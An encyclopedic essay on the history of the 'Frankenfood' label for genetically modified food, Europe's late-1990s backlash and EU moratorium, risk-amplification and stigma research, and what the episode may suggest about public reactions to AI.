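# The "Frankenfood" label for GM crops and its lessons for communicating AI risk

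## Where did the word "Frankenfood" come from, and what happened to GM food in Europe?

"Frankenfood" is a derogatory name for genetically modified (GM) food, which is made from organisms whose DNA has been changed by genetic engineering. The word joins "food" to Frankenstein, the scientist in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel who makes a living creature and loses control of it. An American professor of English coined it in 1992. It spread widely in the late 1990s, when shoppers, supermarkets and governments in much of Western Europe turned against GM food. Social scientists have since studied the episode as a case of how societies respond to risk. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite it as a precedent, some as an example of an overblown fear and others as a warning about technologies whose makers lose public trust.

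Genetic engineers add or alter a gene in a plant to produce a trait that breeders could not easily get by crossing. Most of the early traits helped growers and processors more than consumers. As Mohorčich recounts in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us…* (2018), Chinese farmers planted virus-resistant tobacco in 1992, and in May 1994 the American company Calgene began selling the first GM food, the Flavr Savr, a tomato that softened slowly and so kept longer. The dominant GM crops came to be soya, maize and cotton that could survive weedkiller or make their own insecticide. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999.

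### The coinage

On 29 May 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a policy statement on foods from new plant varieties. Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains that under this policy the agency would presume that genetically engineered foods were "generally recognized as safe", a legal category exempt from the rules on food additives. Companies did not have to submit a product for review before selling it. The FDA reasoned that a food's safety depends on its characteristics, not on how it was produced.

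Sheldon Krimsky attacked the decision in the *New York Times* on 1 June. Paul Lewis, who taught English at Boston College, agreed in a letter printed on 16 June, which Barrett (1999), in *new term?*, reproduced for a mailing list of dialect scholars. Lewis joked that ever since Shelley's "baron" rolled an improved human out of the lab, scientists had been bringing such things to life. "If they want to sell us Frankenfood, perhaps it's time to ...", Lewis wrote, and then to light torches and head for the castle. The mob with torches comes from Hollywood and does not appear in Shelley's novel. Lewis objected to the exemption of engineered crops from case-by-case review at least as much as to the tomatoes themselves.

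By October the *Boston Globe* was running a profile of Lewis under the headline "He Created a Monster Word". According to its abstract, which Barrett (1999) also posted in *Frankenfood*, several newspapers had already picked up the word. The librarian Fred Shapiro (1999) searched the Nexis news database and was satisfied that Lewis had coined it.

The longer phrase "Frankenstein food" is older than its use for GM crops. Word Histories' *'Frankenstein food'* traces it to a 1971 Weight Watchers column, where it meant a food the dieter could not resist. Other writers attached the monster's name to industrial processing. In 1969 a letter writer denounced "Frankenstein food technologists" for bleaching flour, and in 1972 a columnist applied the name to franchise restaurants. The earliest uses for GM food that Word Histories found date from 1994, in a letter to the Long Island paper *Newsday* and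 then in the London press. Writers were therefore already applying the Frankenstein framing, which presents a technology as a creature that its maker cannot control or should not have made, to food before any GM product reached shops.

### Britain before the storm

British shoppers accepted GM food at first. In February 1996 Sainsbury's began selling purée made from GM tomatoes in 100 supermarkets, and Safeway sold it too. The modification slowed the enzyme that rots the fruit, which cut waste. Chemistry World's *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves* records that the cans were labelled as GM and stood beside conventional purée. The GM purée was also cheaper. According to Times Higher Education's *A puree genius at his work*, 29p paid for 170 grams of it or 142 grams of the conventional kind, and customers bought 1.6 million cans in two and a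 half years.

Two events in 1996 changed the setting for GM food. In March the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that doctors had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that its most likely source was beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Many people concluded that officials could not be trusted to keep food safe. In the autumn, North American exporters began shipping soya and maize to Europe with GM and conventional crops mixed together. Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for the British Parliament's science office, argue that the soya mattered most to the GM dispute. Shoppers could choose whether to buy a labelled can of purée, but soya went into a large and uncertain number of processed foods, and nobody could tell which ones.

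The sales record partly supports them. Shoppers kept buying the purée for two years after the BSE announcement, so distrust of officials did not by itself put them off a GM product that was labelled and cheap. The purée still held half the market at the two chains in spring 1998, according to The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes*. The same article reported that Iceland, a frozen-food chain, would use no GM-derived ingredients in its own-label goods from 1 May. Iceland wanted to be known as the only big food retailer offering customers a choice.

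More opponents came forward that summer. In June the Prince of Wales called for a public debate on whether Britain should grow GM crops. In July English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, asked for a three-year halt to commercial planting, and in August the House of Commons banned GM food from its own restaurants. Howarth's doctoral thesis on the dispute, *Discursive intersections of newspapers and policy elites* (2012), treats the Prince's intervention and an experiment on rats as the two turning points. Before these, newspapers had covered GM food sporadically and with mixed feelings.

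### Pusztai's potatoes

Árpád Pusztai, a protein scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, had fed rats potatoes carrying a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that poisons some insects. The potatoes were an experimental line that nobody intended for human consumption. In a television documentary broadcast in August 1998, before publishing any results, Pusztai claimed that the rats had stunted growth and weakened immune systems.

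Some rats in the experiment ate ordinary potatoes with the same lectin mixed in, and their guts did not show the changes that Pusztai saw in the rats on GM potatoes. He inferred that the process of genetic modification, not the lectin, had done the harm. If he was right, any GM food might be harmful.

The institute suspended Pusztai, seized the data and forbade him to speak in public. Its press releases also named the wrong lectin, one from the jack bean that is toxic to mammals. The agriculture minister and the government's chief scientist then dismissed the findings, saying the potatoes contained a known poison, which they did not. In October an internal audit concluded that the data did not support Pusztai's conclusions.

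The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent the data to six anonymous reviewers and in June 1999 published a harsh verdict, criticising the experiments' design, the small number of rats, the uncertain composition of the diets and the statistical methods. Pusztai replied that the reviewers had seen only internal reports, which left out the design. When *The Lancet* published some of the data that October, the paper described differences in the thickness of the gut lining but reported no effect on growth or immunity, which were what had alarmed television viewers. The study was weak evidence about GM food from the start, but its flaws did not change the fact that a scientist had raised a doubt on television and lost his job over it.

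### February 1999

On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* published a letter supporting Pusztai from some twenty scientists brought together by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. GM food led the national news for the next eight to ten days.

The campaign against GM food had started before the letter. In early February, William Hague, the leader of the Opposition, had called for a halt to "Frankenstein foods", ending a long agreement between the parties on biotechnology. The *Daily Mail* launched its campaign on 6 February, the *Independent on Sunday* followed a day later, and the *Mirror* joined on 15 February with a demand for labelling. When Tony Blair, the prime minister, let it be known that he ate GM food and thought it safe, the *Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster", while the *Daily Telegraph* reported the same news as "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods". Greenpeace tipped four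 tonnes of GM soya outside his front door. A former chair of the committee that had approved the tomato purée protested, in Times Higher Education's *'Frankenstein' foods*, that "Nobody has died, nobody is even sick."

Many scientists blamed the press, and a House of Lords committee commissioned Durant and Lindsey to study the coverage. They collected 1,854 articles on biotechnology or genetics published in 11 national newspapers between 8 January and 8 June 1999, excluding those on routine forensic DNA tests. They coded each article for format, author, subject and references to BSE and organic farming. Researchers at the London School of Economics checked 5% of the sample and put the reliability of the coding at 94%. Durant and Lindsey also divided the period into phases, with a further "aftermath" from June, and counted which kinds of journalist had written the news stories.

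| Phase (1999) | Political | Environmental | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude (to 31 January) | 41% | 18% | 5% |
| Gathering storm (1–10 February) | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| Storm breaks (11–12 February) | 45% | 9% | 0% |
| Storm (13–20 February) | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Heavy rain (to 8 June) | 32% | 19% | 13% |

Science correspondents never wrote more than 15% of the news stories, and in the two days when the story broke they wrote none. They were more prominent in the longer feature articles. Editors treated GM food as an issue of politics, the environment and consumer rights, which helps explain why scientists found the coverage so foreign.

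Overall, 13% of the articles on GM food mentioned BSE, as did 25% of those from the prelude. Durant and Lindsey take this as strong confirmation that the BSE crisis helped to bring on the GM debate, which goes a little far. The counts show that journalists had the comparison in mind early, before there was much GM news to report, but they don't measure what readers were thinking.

Durant and Lindsey also found that coverage differed between papers that campaigned, including the *Guardian* and the *Mail*, and papers that did not, such as *The Times*, while the distinction between tabloids and broadsheets explained little. In the prelude, about a third of the campaigning papers' output on GM food was commentary, while the other papers printed no commentary on it. "Frankenfoods" and the alleged harm to health appeared only in campaigning papers. Part of this contrast results from the classification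 itself, because Durant and Lindsey used sensational headlines and emotive language to decide which papers counted as campaigning. The early commentary is better evidence that these papers led and the rest followed. Even so, Durant and Lindsey doubt that editors would have campaigned without some confidence that readers already agreed with them, and they think another trigger might have worked as well as the Pusztai letter.

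### Opinion across Europe

The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys help to check how far the British press could have been responsible. Interviewers asked people in each EU country whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, classed people as "opponents" if they found GM food risky and answered no to the other three questions, and as supporters if they answered yes to those three, whether or not they saw a risk. Gaskell called these two groups together the "decided public". Opponents made up 39% of it in 1996 and 53% in 1999.

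| Country | Opponents, 1996 | Opponents, 1999 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | +30 |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | +26 |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | +25 |
| United Kingdom | 33% | 53% | +20 |
| France | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Ireland | 27% | 44% | +17 |
| Portugal | 28% | 45% | +17 |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | +12 |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | +8 |
| Finland | 23% | 31% | +8 |
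| Germany | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | +1 |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | +1 |

Opposition to GM food grew faster in Greece, Luxembourg and Belgium than in Britain, which the *Daily Mail*'s campaign doesn't explain. Austrians and Swedes were already hostile before the campaign began.

These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out about half of the people interviewed. Across the whole sample, opponents rose from 20% to 24%, while supporters of both kinds fell from 32% to 21%. Support fell more than opposition rose, with much of the lost support going to mixed answers or no answer. Europeans still favoured genetic tests and GM medicines by wide margins, so they had not turned against biotechnology in general. Gaskell attributes this difference to people tolerating risk when they can see a benefit, which the first GM foods did not offer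 them.

### The shops and the moratorium

Supermarkets acted before governments did. Durant and Lindsey date the big British chains' mass retreat from GM food to the week of 14 March 1999. Halweil lists Sainsbury's, Safeway, Carrefour in France and Pryca in Spain among the retailers that pledged to remove GM ingredients from their own brands, while Nestlé and Unilever agreed to phase them out of the products they sold in Britain. Sainsbury's also dropped the tomato purée. Gaskell says the chains acted more to protect their competitive position than out of worry about safety, but customers concluded that the food had been unsafe. People in British focus groups said, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

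Companies needed EU approval to market a new GM crop, and enough member states voting together could delay approval. At a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients, and they urged the Commission to submit a draft without delay. Their statement, *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), cites "the need to restore public and market confidence". The Independent quoted a Commission spokesman as telling reporters that "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products".

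The halt had no legal basis. According to a written answer in Hansard (1999), the Council's lawyers had advised ministers that they could not suspend the existing directive. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) quotes Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, describing the result to the press as "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that".

This is why accounts disagree about how long the moratorium lasted. BBC News (2004) counted six years and Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) counted five. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), complained of a moratorium dating from October 1998. The EU denied there had been one. According to the WTO (2006), the panel ruled that a general de facto moratorium had applied between June 1999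 and August 2003, and that it broke trade rules by causing undue delay. August 2003 is the month the WTO set up the panel, and approvals resumed only later. They had also dried up in practice before June 1999. *Commission give the green light to GM crop*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, dates the last approval of a GM food before the halt to April 1998.

The next approval came on 19 May 2004. National ministers had not reached a qualified majority for or against a GM sweet corn called Bt11, made by the Swiss company Syngenta, so the decision fell to the Commission, which authorised it for ten years. Importers could sell the corn in Europe if they labelled it as coming from a GM plant, but European farmers still could not grow it.

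## How do social amplification and stigma explain the backlash?

European shoppers, supermarkets and governments turned against GM food, though nobody had shown that the products on sale there had harmed anyone. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues had already proposed a framework for such cases in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause strong public concern and large economic losses. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The escaped radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power.

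Few people have direct experience of a hazard such as radiation. Most hear about it from others, who choose what to pass on and add their own interpretation. This can strengthen or weaken the public response, a process called the social amplification of risk.

Attenuation, the weakening of public response to a risk, can be dangerous. Kasperson and colleagues pointed to radon (a radioactive gas that collects in houses), smoking and driving without seat belts, all well-documented hazards that drew relatively little public interest. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a later review, adds the American opioid crisis. Before 2011 the public responded weakly to mounting signs of harm, and the crisis grew into a national emergency.

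### From a television programme to a moratorium

The process starts with a risk event, which can be an accident or just a report that something has caused harm. Pusztai's television appearance in August 1998 therefore counts as one, even though nobody could buy the potatoes.

An event produces signals, or pieces of information about the risk. Kasperson and colleagues divide a message into facts, the conclusions drawn from them, the values used to judge those conclusions, and any symbols attached. Pusztai reported that rats had grown poorly and concluded that the process of genetic modification was to blame. Newspapers later added a symbol, Frankenstein's monster. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the single most powerful way to amplify or attenuate a message.

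Signals then pass through amplification stations, which are people, groups or institutions that interpret them and pass them on. Scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends can all be stations, and each can alter a message when interpreting it and again when retelling it. In Pusztai's case, the stations included the Rowett Institute, government ministers, Friends of the Earth and the newspapers. *The paradoxes of genetically modified foods* (Dixon, 1999), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, also lists celebrity chefs among those who had made the debate more heated. Some stations tried to calm the public, but the official account of the potatoes was wrong.

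In a second GM dispute, the message changed as different organizations passed it on. In May 1999 the journal *Nature* printed a letter with preliminary evidence that pollen from GM maize could harm monarch butterfly caterpillars. *Measuring the Meaning of Words in Contexts* (Leydesdorff and Hellsten, 2006) compares the letter with press releases from Cornell University, where the monarch researchers worked, the Union of Concerned Scientists, Greenpeace, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a lobby group. For each document, the paper maps which words tended to occur in the same paragraphs.

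In the letter, "pollen" and "monarch" fell into separate clusters because it discussed the suspected cause and the effect in different places. In all four press releases, they shared one. The Union of Concerned Scientists made the butterfly central, while Greenpeace gave more prominence to the companies and to other countries. The industry group wrote of "potential risks". Five documents are a small sample, and such maps don't reveal whether a text exaggerates. But they show that the wording changed most when the finding left the scientific journal, starting with the university's own press office.

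Kasperson and colleagues expected the volume of information, how disputed and dramatic it is, and the symbols it carries to strengthen a response. British coverage in February 1999 had all four features. According to *Franken-fears*, a news report from that year, George Gaskell believed that the sheer amount of coverage led people to think GM food must be dangerous and important. Amplification stations, such as newspapers, also filter a subject by passing on some aspects and dropping others. Li's 2006 thesis on the British press, *Framing the Debate*, found that newspapers told one dominant story across many different GM events, with risk as the crucial issue.

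The public response to an event depends partly on what people think it reveals about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause far more alarm if it suggests that nobody has the technology under control. Kasperson and colleagues also suggest that people may infer that experts don't understand a hazard when scientists argue over whether a study is valid, and that managers are hiding something when an official resigns on grounds of conscience. The Pusztai affair resembled both situations, which helps explain why discrediting the experiment did not end the controversy.

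The last stage is ripple effects, the secondary consequences of a risk event. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a cheese of which Switzerland had to destroy 200 tons because of bacteria. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made the cheese. GM tomato purée suffered in a similar way when Sainsbury's dropped it, even though Pusztai had tested potatoes. A ripple effect can then become a new signal of risk. Shoppers, for example, took the supermarkets' retreat as proof that the food had been unsafe. Governments added to the ripple effects with the de facto moratorium.

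Kasperson and colleagues list lower acceptance of other technologies among the possible effects of social amplification, but Europeans continued to support GM medicines. The backlash also spread only weakly to the United States. BioCentury's *Bringing 'Frankenfood' campaign to the U.S* reported in June 1999 that the American media and public had mostly ignored the European uproar. The framework can be used to describe after the fact how a backlash spread or stayed contained, but an observer in 1998 could not have used it to predict which would happen.

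### Amplified from what?

The word "amplification" suggests that a risk has an original, correct level. Two early critics, Rayner and Rip, objected that the framework treats the experts' estimate as that level and everything that follows as distortion. *It was titanic*, a commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, adds that it is unclear whether the coverage or the risk itself is being amplified.

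In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues rejected the distinction between "true" and "distorted" risk. They argued that technical estimates leave out things people reasonably care about, such as whether they chose to take a risk and whether they can trust those managing it. Amplification can therefore correct an estimate that was too narrow. But Kasperson and colleagues selected their puzzling cases by looking for risks that experts considered minor, so in practice they still judged public reactions against the experts' view.

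In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues answer the critics with later work by Busby and others, who study how people come to hold views that others dispute instead of asking who is right about the risk. This approach removes the bias towards experts, but researchers can then no longer use the framework to show that a response was excessive. Those who applied the framework to the opioid crisis found it useful for organising the history, but they also could not use it to judge whether society had responded appropriately.

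Calling a public response "amplified" before the danger is known assumes that the response was exaggerated. In a 2002 summary of British research on the social amplification framework, the Environment Agency used BSE as an example of an amplified risk. Kunreuther and Slovic (1999) were more careful in *Coping with Stigma*. They wrote that the reaction might count as a public health miracle if avoiding British beef had prevented an epidemic, but that it was wildly exaggerated if there had been little danger. The science could not yet settle which was true.

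Another objection comes from *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which concluded that the framework raised useful questions but did not adequately explain how varied media and their audiences affect each other. The study examined newspaper and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999, the months of the GM controversy, and how people interpreted it. People compared what experts and reporters told them with their own experience and other sources rather than passively absorbing it, and the media also responded to what audiences already cared about.

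This fits Durant and Lindsey's suspicion that editors campaigned against GM food because they thought readers already agreed. It also weakens any account in which the *Daily Mail* simply amplified concern. The Environment Agency's summary adds that journalists quickly fit a new risk into a template from an earlier one, as British papers did when they compared GM food with BSE.

The 1988 paper partly answers this criticism, since it treats recipients as people who interpret information and discuss it with others. But it still describes signals as passing from source to receiver, which leaves little room for audiences to influence the source. The 2022 review acknowledges that researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into explaining how it changes minds. Some critics object that the framework can't be tested, and the review replies that the framework was never a theory and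 can organise evidence without making predictions. That is a fair defence of its usefulness, but it also means that fitting the GM story into the framework's steps does not confirm it.

### How food acquires a stigma

Amplification describes how concern about GM food spread, but it does not by itself explain why shoppers came to avoid a whole class of products, including ones nobody had complained about. Kasperson and colleagues included stigma among the public's possible responses, and other researchers developed the idea further.

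The ancient Greeks used "stigma" for a mark placed on a person to signify disgrace. In *Talking About Recycled Water*, Slovic (2009) describes stigma today as a process in which an observer notices a characteristic that seems to make someone flawed or deviant, then denigrates or avoids that person. In *Technological Stigma*, Gregory, Flynn and Slovic (1995) extended the concept to products, places and technologies. They distinguished stigma from ordinary fear of a hazard. People shun a stigmatised thing partly because it seems to have spoiled something that was good or natural.

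Stigma is sometimes justified. Kunreuther and Slovic point out that a restaurant with poor hygiene deserves its stigma, and that the fear of losing customers may keep other restaurants clean. In *Stigma happens*, Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994) treated the stigma of nuclear waste as a symptom of fundamental problems in how authorities choose disposal sites. A similar argument applies to GM soya, because European shoppers got it without being given a choice.

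The best-known food case before GM was Alar, a chemical used on apples. In 1989 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar could cause cancer, based on animal tests that used doses large enough to be acutely toxic. Millions of people stopped buying apples, and growers claimed losses of more than $100 million. Kunreuther and Slovic believe the losses would have been greater if growers had not soon stopped using Alar.

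That remedy was unavailable for GM food. Apples could be sold without Alar, but genetic modification made a GM tomato a distinct product, so a shop could remove the stigma only by removing the food. According to BioCentury, the public relations specialists behind the Alar campaign were also trying in 1999 to bring the "Frankenfood" campaign to the United States.

GM soya looked like any other soya, so people who wanted to avoid it could not recognise it by sight. The name "Frankenfood" could mark it for them, as a visible blemish does in other cases of stigma. The name defined a food by one fact about how the plant was bred, and it covered a tomato, a soybean and an experimental potato alike, whichever gene each contained. It also gave people someone to blame, the scientist who had made the food. Internet images later made the supposed deformity visible. Communication Currents, a magazine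 of the American National Communication Association, describes square oranges, blue-tinted strawberries and maize with an alien's face. None of this establishes how many people stopped buying GM food because of the name.

### What changed when the coverage faded

Most studies of amplification begin after the alarm has started, so they have no earlier measurement for comparison. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) used data on British attitudes from before, during and after the surge of coverage in spring 1999. Perceived risk rose as reporting increased and fell as it declined. Perceived benefit fell and did not recover. Trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public did not change.

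Perceived risk rose and then fell, as Kasperson and colleagues would expect. This is better evidence than a count of headlines because it measures what people thought. But the study cannot isolate the newspapers' effect, because supermarkets and politicians were changing course in the same months. Frewer and colleagues describe the loss of perceived benefit as apparently permanent, while *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, a later review, says only that it lasted at least a year.

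For the makers of GM food, shoppers' lasting doubts about its benefits were more serious than their temporary fear. Shoppers may return to a product once their fear fades, but they have little reason to if they see no benefit in it.

The result on trust is harder to fit with stigma theory. Kunreuther and Slovic wrote in 1999 that a single mishap can destroy trust instantly, and that more trust should reduce both perceived risk and stigma. Yet Frewer and colleagues found that trust in regulators stayed the same while perceived risk rose and fell. Their finding is about change during the coverage, so it does not show how much people trusted regulators beforehand or whether BSE had already damaged that trust.

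A year later, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) tested whether trust drives attitudes at all. For *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, they recruited 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. They measured each person's attitude to genetic modification in food, then handed out information and asked for opinions on a GM beer or yoghurt. Some participants received details about the product and others a balanced account of the technology. The researchers attributed the material to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source.

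In the experiment, people's existing attitudes to GM food influenced how far they trusted the source of the information, but their trust in the source did not determine how they reacted to it. Those who already disliked GM food tended to doubt the motives of whoever provided the information. The industry therefore probably could not have ended the backlash by finding a more respected spokesperson. Years of good or bad conduct by regulators could still shape the attitudes that people bring to such an experiment.

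### What the word itself did

British shoppers bought the purée for years after newspapers began using the word "Frankenfood", so the word alone was not enough to turn people against GM food, though it may have helped once a dispute was under way. *Focus On Metaphors* (Hellsten, 2003) traced its use on the web. According to Leydesdorff and Hellsten's summary of the results, campaign groups used the word to stir emotions that could lead to consumer action, participants in online discussion groups used it to name worries they already had, and newspapers used it as a short, catchy term for a political issue. It moved from consumer campaigns to the response of Monsanto, the American company that sold GM seeds, and then into political reporting in *The Times*. In the terms of the 1988 framework, it was a symbol that many stations could pass on without agreeing about anything else.

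Leydesdorff and Hellsten also searched AltaVista for pages containing either "Frankenfood" or both "Frankenstein" and "food". The search returned 125 documents for 1996, 957 for 1999 and 45,336 for 2003. When they mapped the words in the titles, they found clear clusters in 1999 and a scattered network in 2003. They concluded that the metaphor no longer organised the debate because people were using it everywhere, including on pages about Halloween parties.

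The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The web was growing quickly, AltaVista dated pages by when they were last modified, and the researchers could retrieve only a fraction of them. One of the main clusters for 1999 came from reviews of a book about technology by the sociologist Bruno Latour and had nothing to do with GM food. Hellsten's finding that campaign groups stopped using the word in 2000 is stronger evidence of a decline.

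None of these studies isolates the effect of the label on what people believed or bought. Researchers could test this by describing the same food to randomly assigned groups, calling it "Frankenfood" for some and "genetically modified food" for others, and comparing the answers. Web pages and newspaper articles show who used the word, but people who chose to write "Frankenfood" probably disliked GM food already.

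Nerlich (2012), who had studied the language of the earlier controversy over GM crops, noticed that when the British debate revived, Frankenstein was largely missing and metaphors of war and battle had taken over. Nerlich had not counted the metaphors systematically, but the observation suggests that opponents did not need the Frankenstein image.

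## Was the GM backlash a panic or a loss of trust, and what do the two readings say about AI?

Writers who compare AI with GM food disagree about why the European backlash happened. The panic reading is that the backlash was an overblown fear and that fear of AI resembles it. The legitimacy reading is that GM food failed in Europe because its makers and regulators lost public trust, and that AI may fail the same way.

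### The panic reading

The panic reading began as an argument about how to regulate crops. Henry Miller ran the FDA's biotechnology office when the agency issued its permissive 1992 policy, and Gregory Conko studied food regulation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a conservative American think tank. In *The Frankenfood Myth*, Miller and Conko (2004) blamed a "happy conspiracy" of activists, bureaucrats and business lobbyists for obstructing what they considered one of the safest technologies ever developed.

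Plant breeders made drastic changes to crops long before genetic engineering. Since the 1930s they have crossed food plants with wild species, and since the 1950s they have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations. *NGO war on biotechnology* (Miller and Conko, 2005) cites conventionally bred potatoes, squash and celery that turned out to contain dangerous levels of natural toxins. Genetic engineers transfer only one or a few known genes, which makes unintended changes easier to detect. Regulators nevertheless demand far more testing of engineered plants, so Miller and Conko conclude that the lowest-risk crops get the most scrutiny.

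They would regulate plants by their traits instead. In *Taking the Scare Out of Biotech Crops*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute interview, Conko gave the example of canola, an oilseed with many weedy relatives in North America. A new gene could spread to those weeds, so some canola varieties might need close scrutiny. Soya has no wild relatives there and would need less. Regulating by traits would also cover some conventionally bred plants for the first time.

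Miller and Conko (2011), in *Science Versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, also reject the assumption that too much regulation does little harm. One of their examples is HarvestPlus, an alliance that develops staple crops rich in vitamins and minerals. Its director said the alliance had no plans to distribute GM varieties because the cost of meeting regulations was high and hard to predict.

Biotechnology companies had asked for more regulation to win public acceptance, but Conko doubted that stricter rules would reassure anyone. He thought that people took special rules as a sign of unusual danger, and that a compulsory GM label would have the same effect. Miller and Conko also saw no use in talking to campaigners, writing that "one cannot have a reasoned debate with a mugger" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004).

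Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation to fight political deepfakes, applied the panic reading to AI-written text in a 2026 essay for GeekWire. Wikipedia's editors had recently banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. Etzioni expects such resistance to follow the same course as the GM protests, with "a loud opening act, a long taper, and a quiet ending".

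Etzioni gives three reasons. First, people can't tell whether the corn syrup in a drink came from GM maize, and many readers can't tell a competent AI draft from a human one. Second, GM seeds raised farmers' yields and cut their costs, and AI text costs almost nothing to produce. Third, voluntary labels serve the minority who still care. The Non-GMO Project has verified more than 50,000 products, and some writers now display "human-written" badges.

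Etzioni first cites American farms, where soybeans that tolerate weedkiller rose from 17% of soybean acres in 1997 to 96% in 2025. A mandatory national label for GM food took effect in January 2022, after two decades of campaigning, and Cornell researchers who studied supermarket scanner data found that it changed almost nothing. Etzioni also writes that concern about GM food in Europe fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019.

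### The legitimacy reading

In 2017 the *Guardian* reported experts' warnings that AI risked a "GM-style" backlash. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili, newly elected president of the British Science Association, made the same comparison a year later. Laursen (2018) reported in *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* that Al-Khalili wanted to engage the public so that politicians would take an interest in AI before it was too late to regulate it well. Otherwise public services might make too little use of the technology, which could increase inequality.

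Al-Khalili, Miller and Conko all thought a backlash would deprive people of something useful, but they recommended nearly opposite remedies. Al-Khalili wanted earlier regulation and more public involvement, while Miller and Conko wanted lighter regulation and no negotiation with the activists.

Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing a technology that promises longer lives and less poverty. Most scientists and policymakers consider its products safe, but some commentators warn of global catastrophe, and science fiction has long used it in stories about hubris. The description fits both AI and genetic engineering. Grotto observes that policymakers know those stories too, so expert agreement about safety may not determine how they govern a technology.

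Ngaire Woods, dean of the school of government at Oxford, argued in The Manila Times in July 2026 that people judge a technology by whether it seems safe, beneficial and responsibly managed, and by whether they trust the institutions that develop, sell and regulate it. Most people can't evaluate a clinical trial or a safety claim about machine learning themselves. By Woods's account, the share of Americans who believed GM food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, even though about 88% of scientists surveyed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered it safe. Woods wants AI companies to help governments design effective regulation instead of undermining them.

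Some opponents of GM food offer a similar explanation. In *Frankenfoods*, Thomas (2024) blames the backlash on corporate overreach, patchy regulation and too little public engagement, but also concedes that claims about "zombie crops" and total ecological collapse made sensible debate almost impossible.

### Safe food and justified complaints

The panic reading is right about the safety of the food. Besides the 88% of scientists Woods cites, Conko pointed in 2004 to some fifteen years of reports in which the US National Research Council had found no reason to think genetic engineering made an organism inherently risky. Two of the council's panels still accepted special rules for GM plants, partly because the public expected them. Conko dismissed the public's expectation as a political argument, but on the legitimacy reading it is a good reason to regulate.

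Critics' complaints about farming and corporate power were better founded. Etzioni concedes that a few companies came to dominate the seed market, that lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup continue, and that farmers overuse herbicides, but adds, "None of it is what the Frankenfood campaign warned about."

Durant and Lindsey list the environmental effects of GM crops and the power of multinational companies among the subjects of the British debate in 1999. Miller and Conko quote an American consumer group's worries about resistant pests and small farmers in order to dismiss them. They reply that pests were developing resistance to pesticides long before GM crops, and Conko notes that conventional breeders can also produce plants that tolerate weedkiller. These points answer the claim that genetic engineering is uniquely dangerous, but not the objections to what companies were using it for.

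In the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review* (2005), a self-described agnostic on GM food found Miller and Conko's attack on excessive precaution compelling but remained unconvinced overall, because Miller and Conko had ignored how often corporations had covered up known safety problems with their products. Those cover-ups gave regulators reasons for caution that came from outside biotechnology.

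### Did GM food win in the end?

Etzioni's acreage figures come from the United States, where the European backlash barely spread. They show that American farmers wanted the seeds, but they are weak evidence about how a backlash ends. European farmers grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Quillette's *Gene editing saves lives so why are western activists opposing it* (2023), which favours the technology, acknowledges that public distrust and lobbying largely kept GM food out of Europe. The EU has authorised dozens of GM varieties for import, mainly as animal feed, but European farmers grow only one GM crop.

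The American label is better evidence, though it counts against the activists' hopes as well as Conko's prediction that a compulsory label would alarm shoppers, which it apparently didn't. British shoppers had also bought tomato purée that was clearly labelled as GM. But by 2022, Americans who wanted to avoid GM food could already look for the Non-GMO Project's mark, so the Cornell result can't show what a compulsory label would have done in the 1990s.

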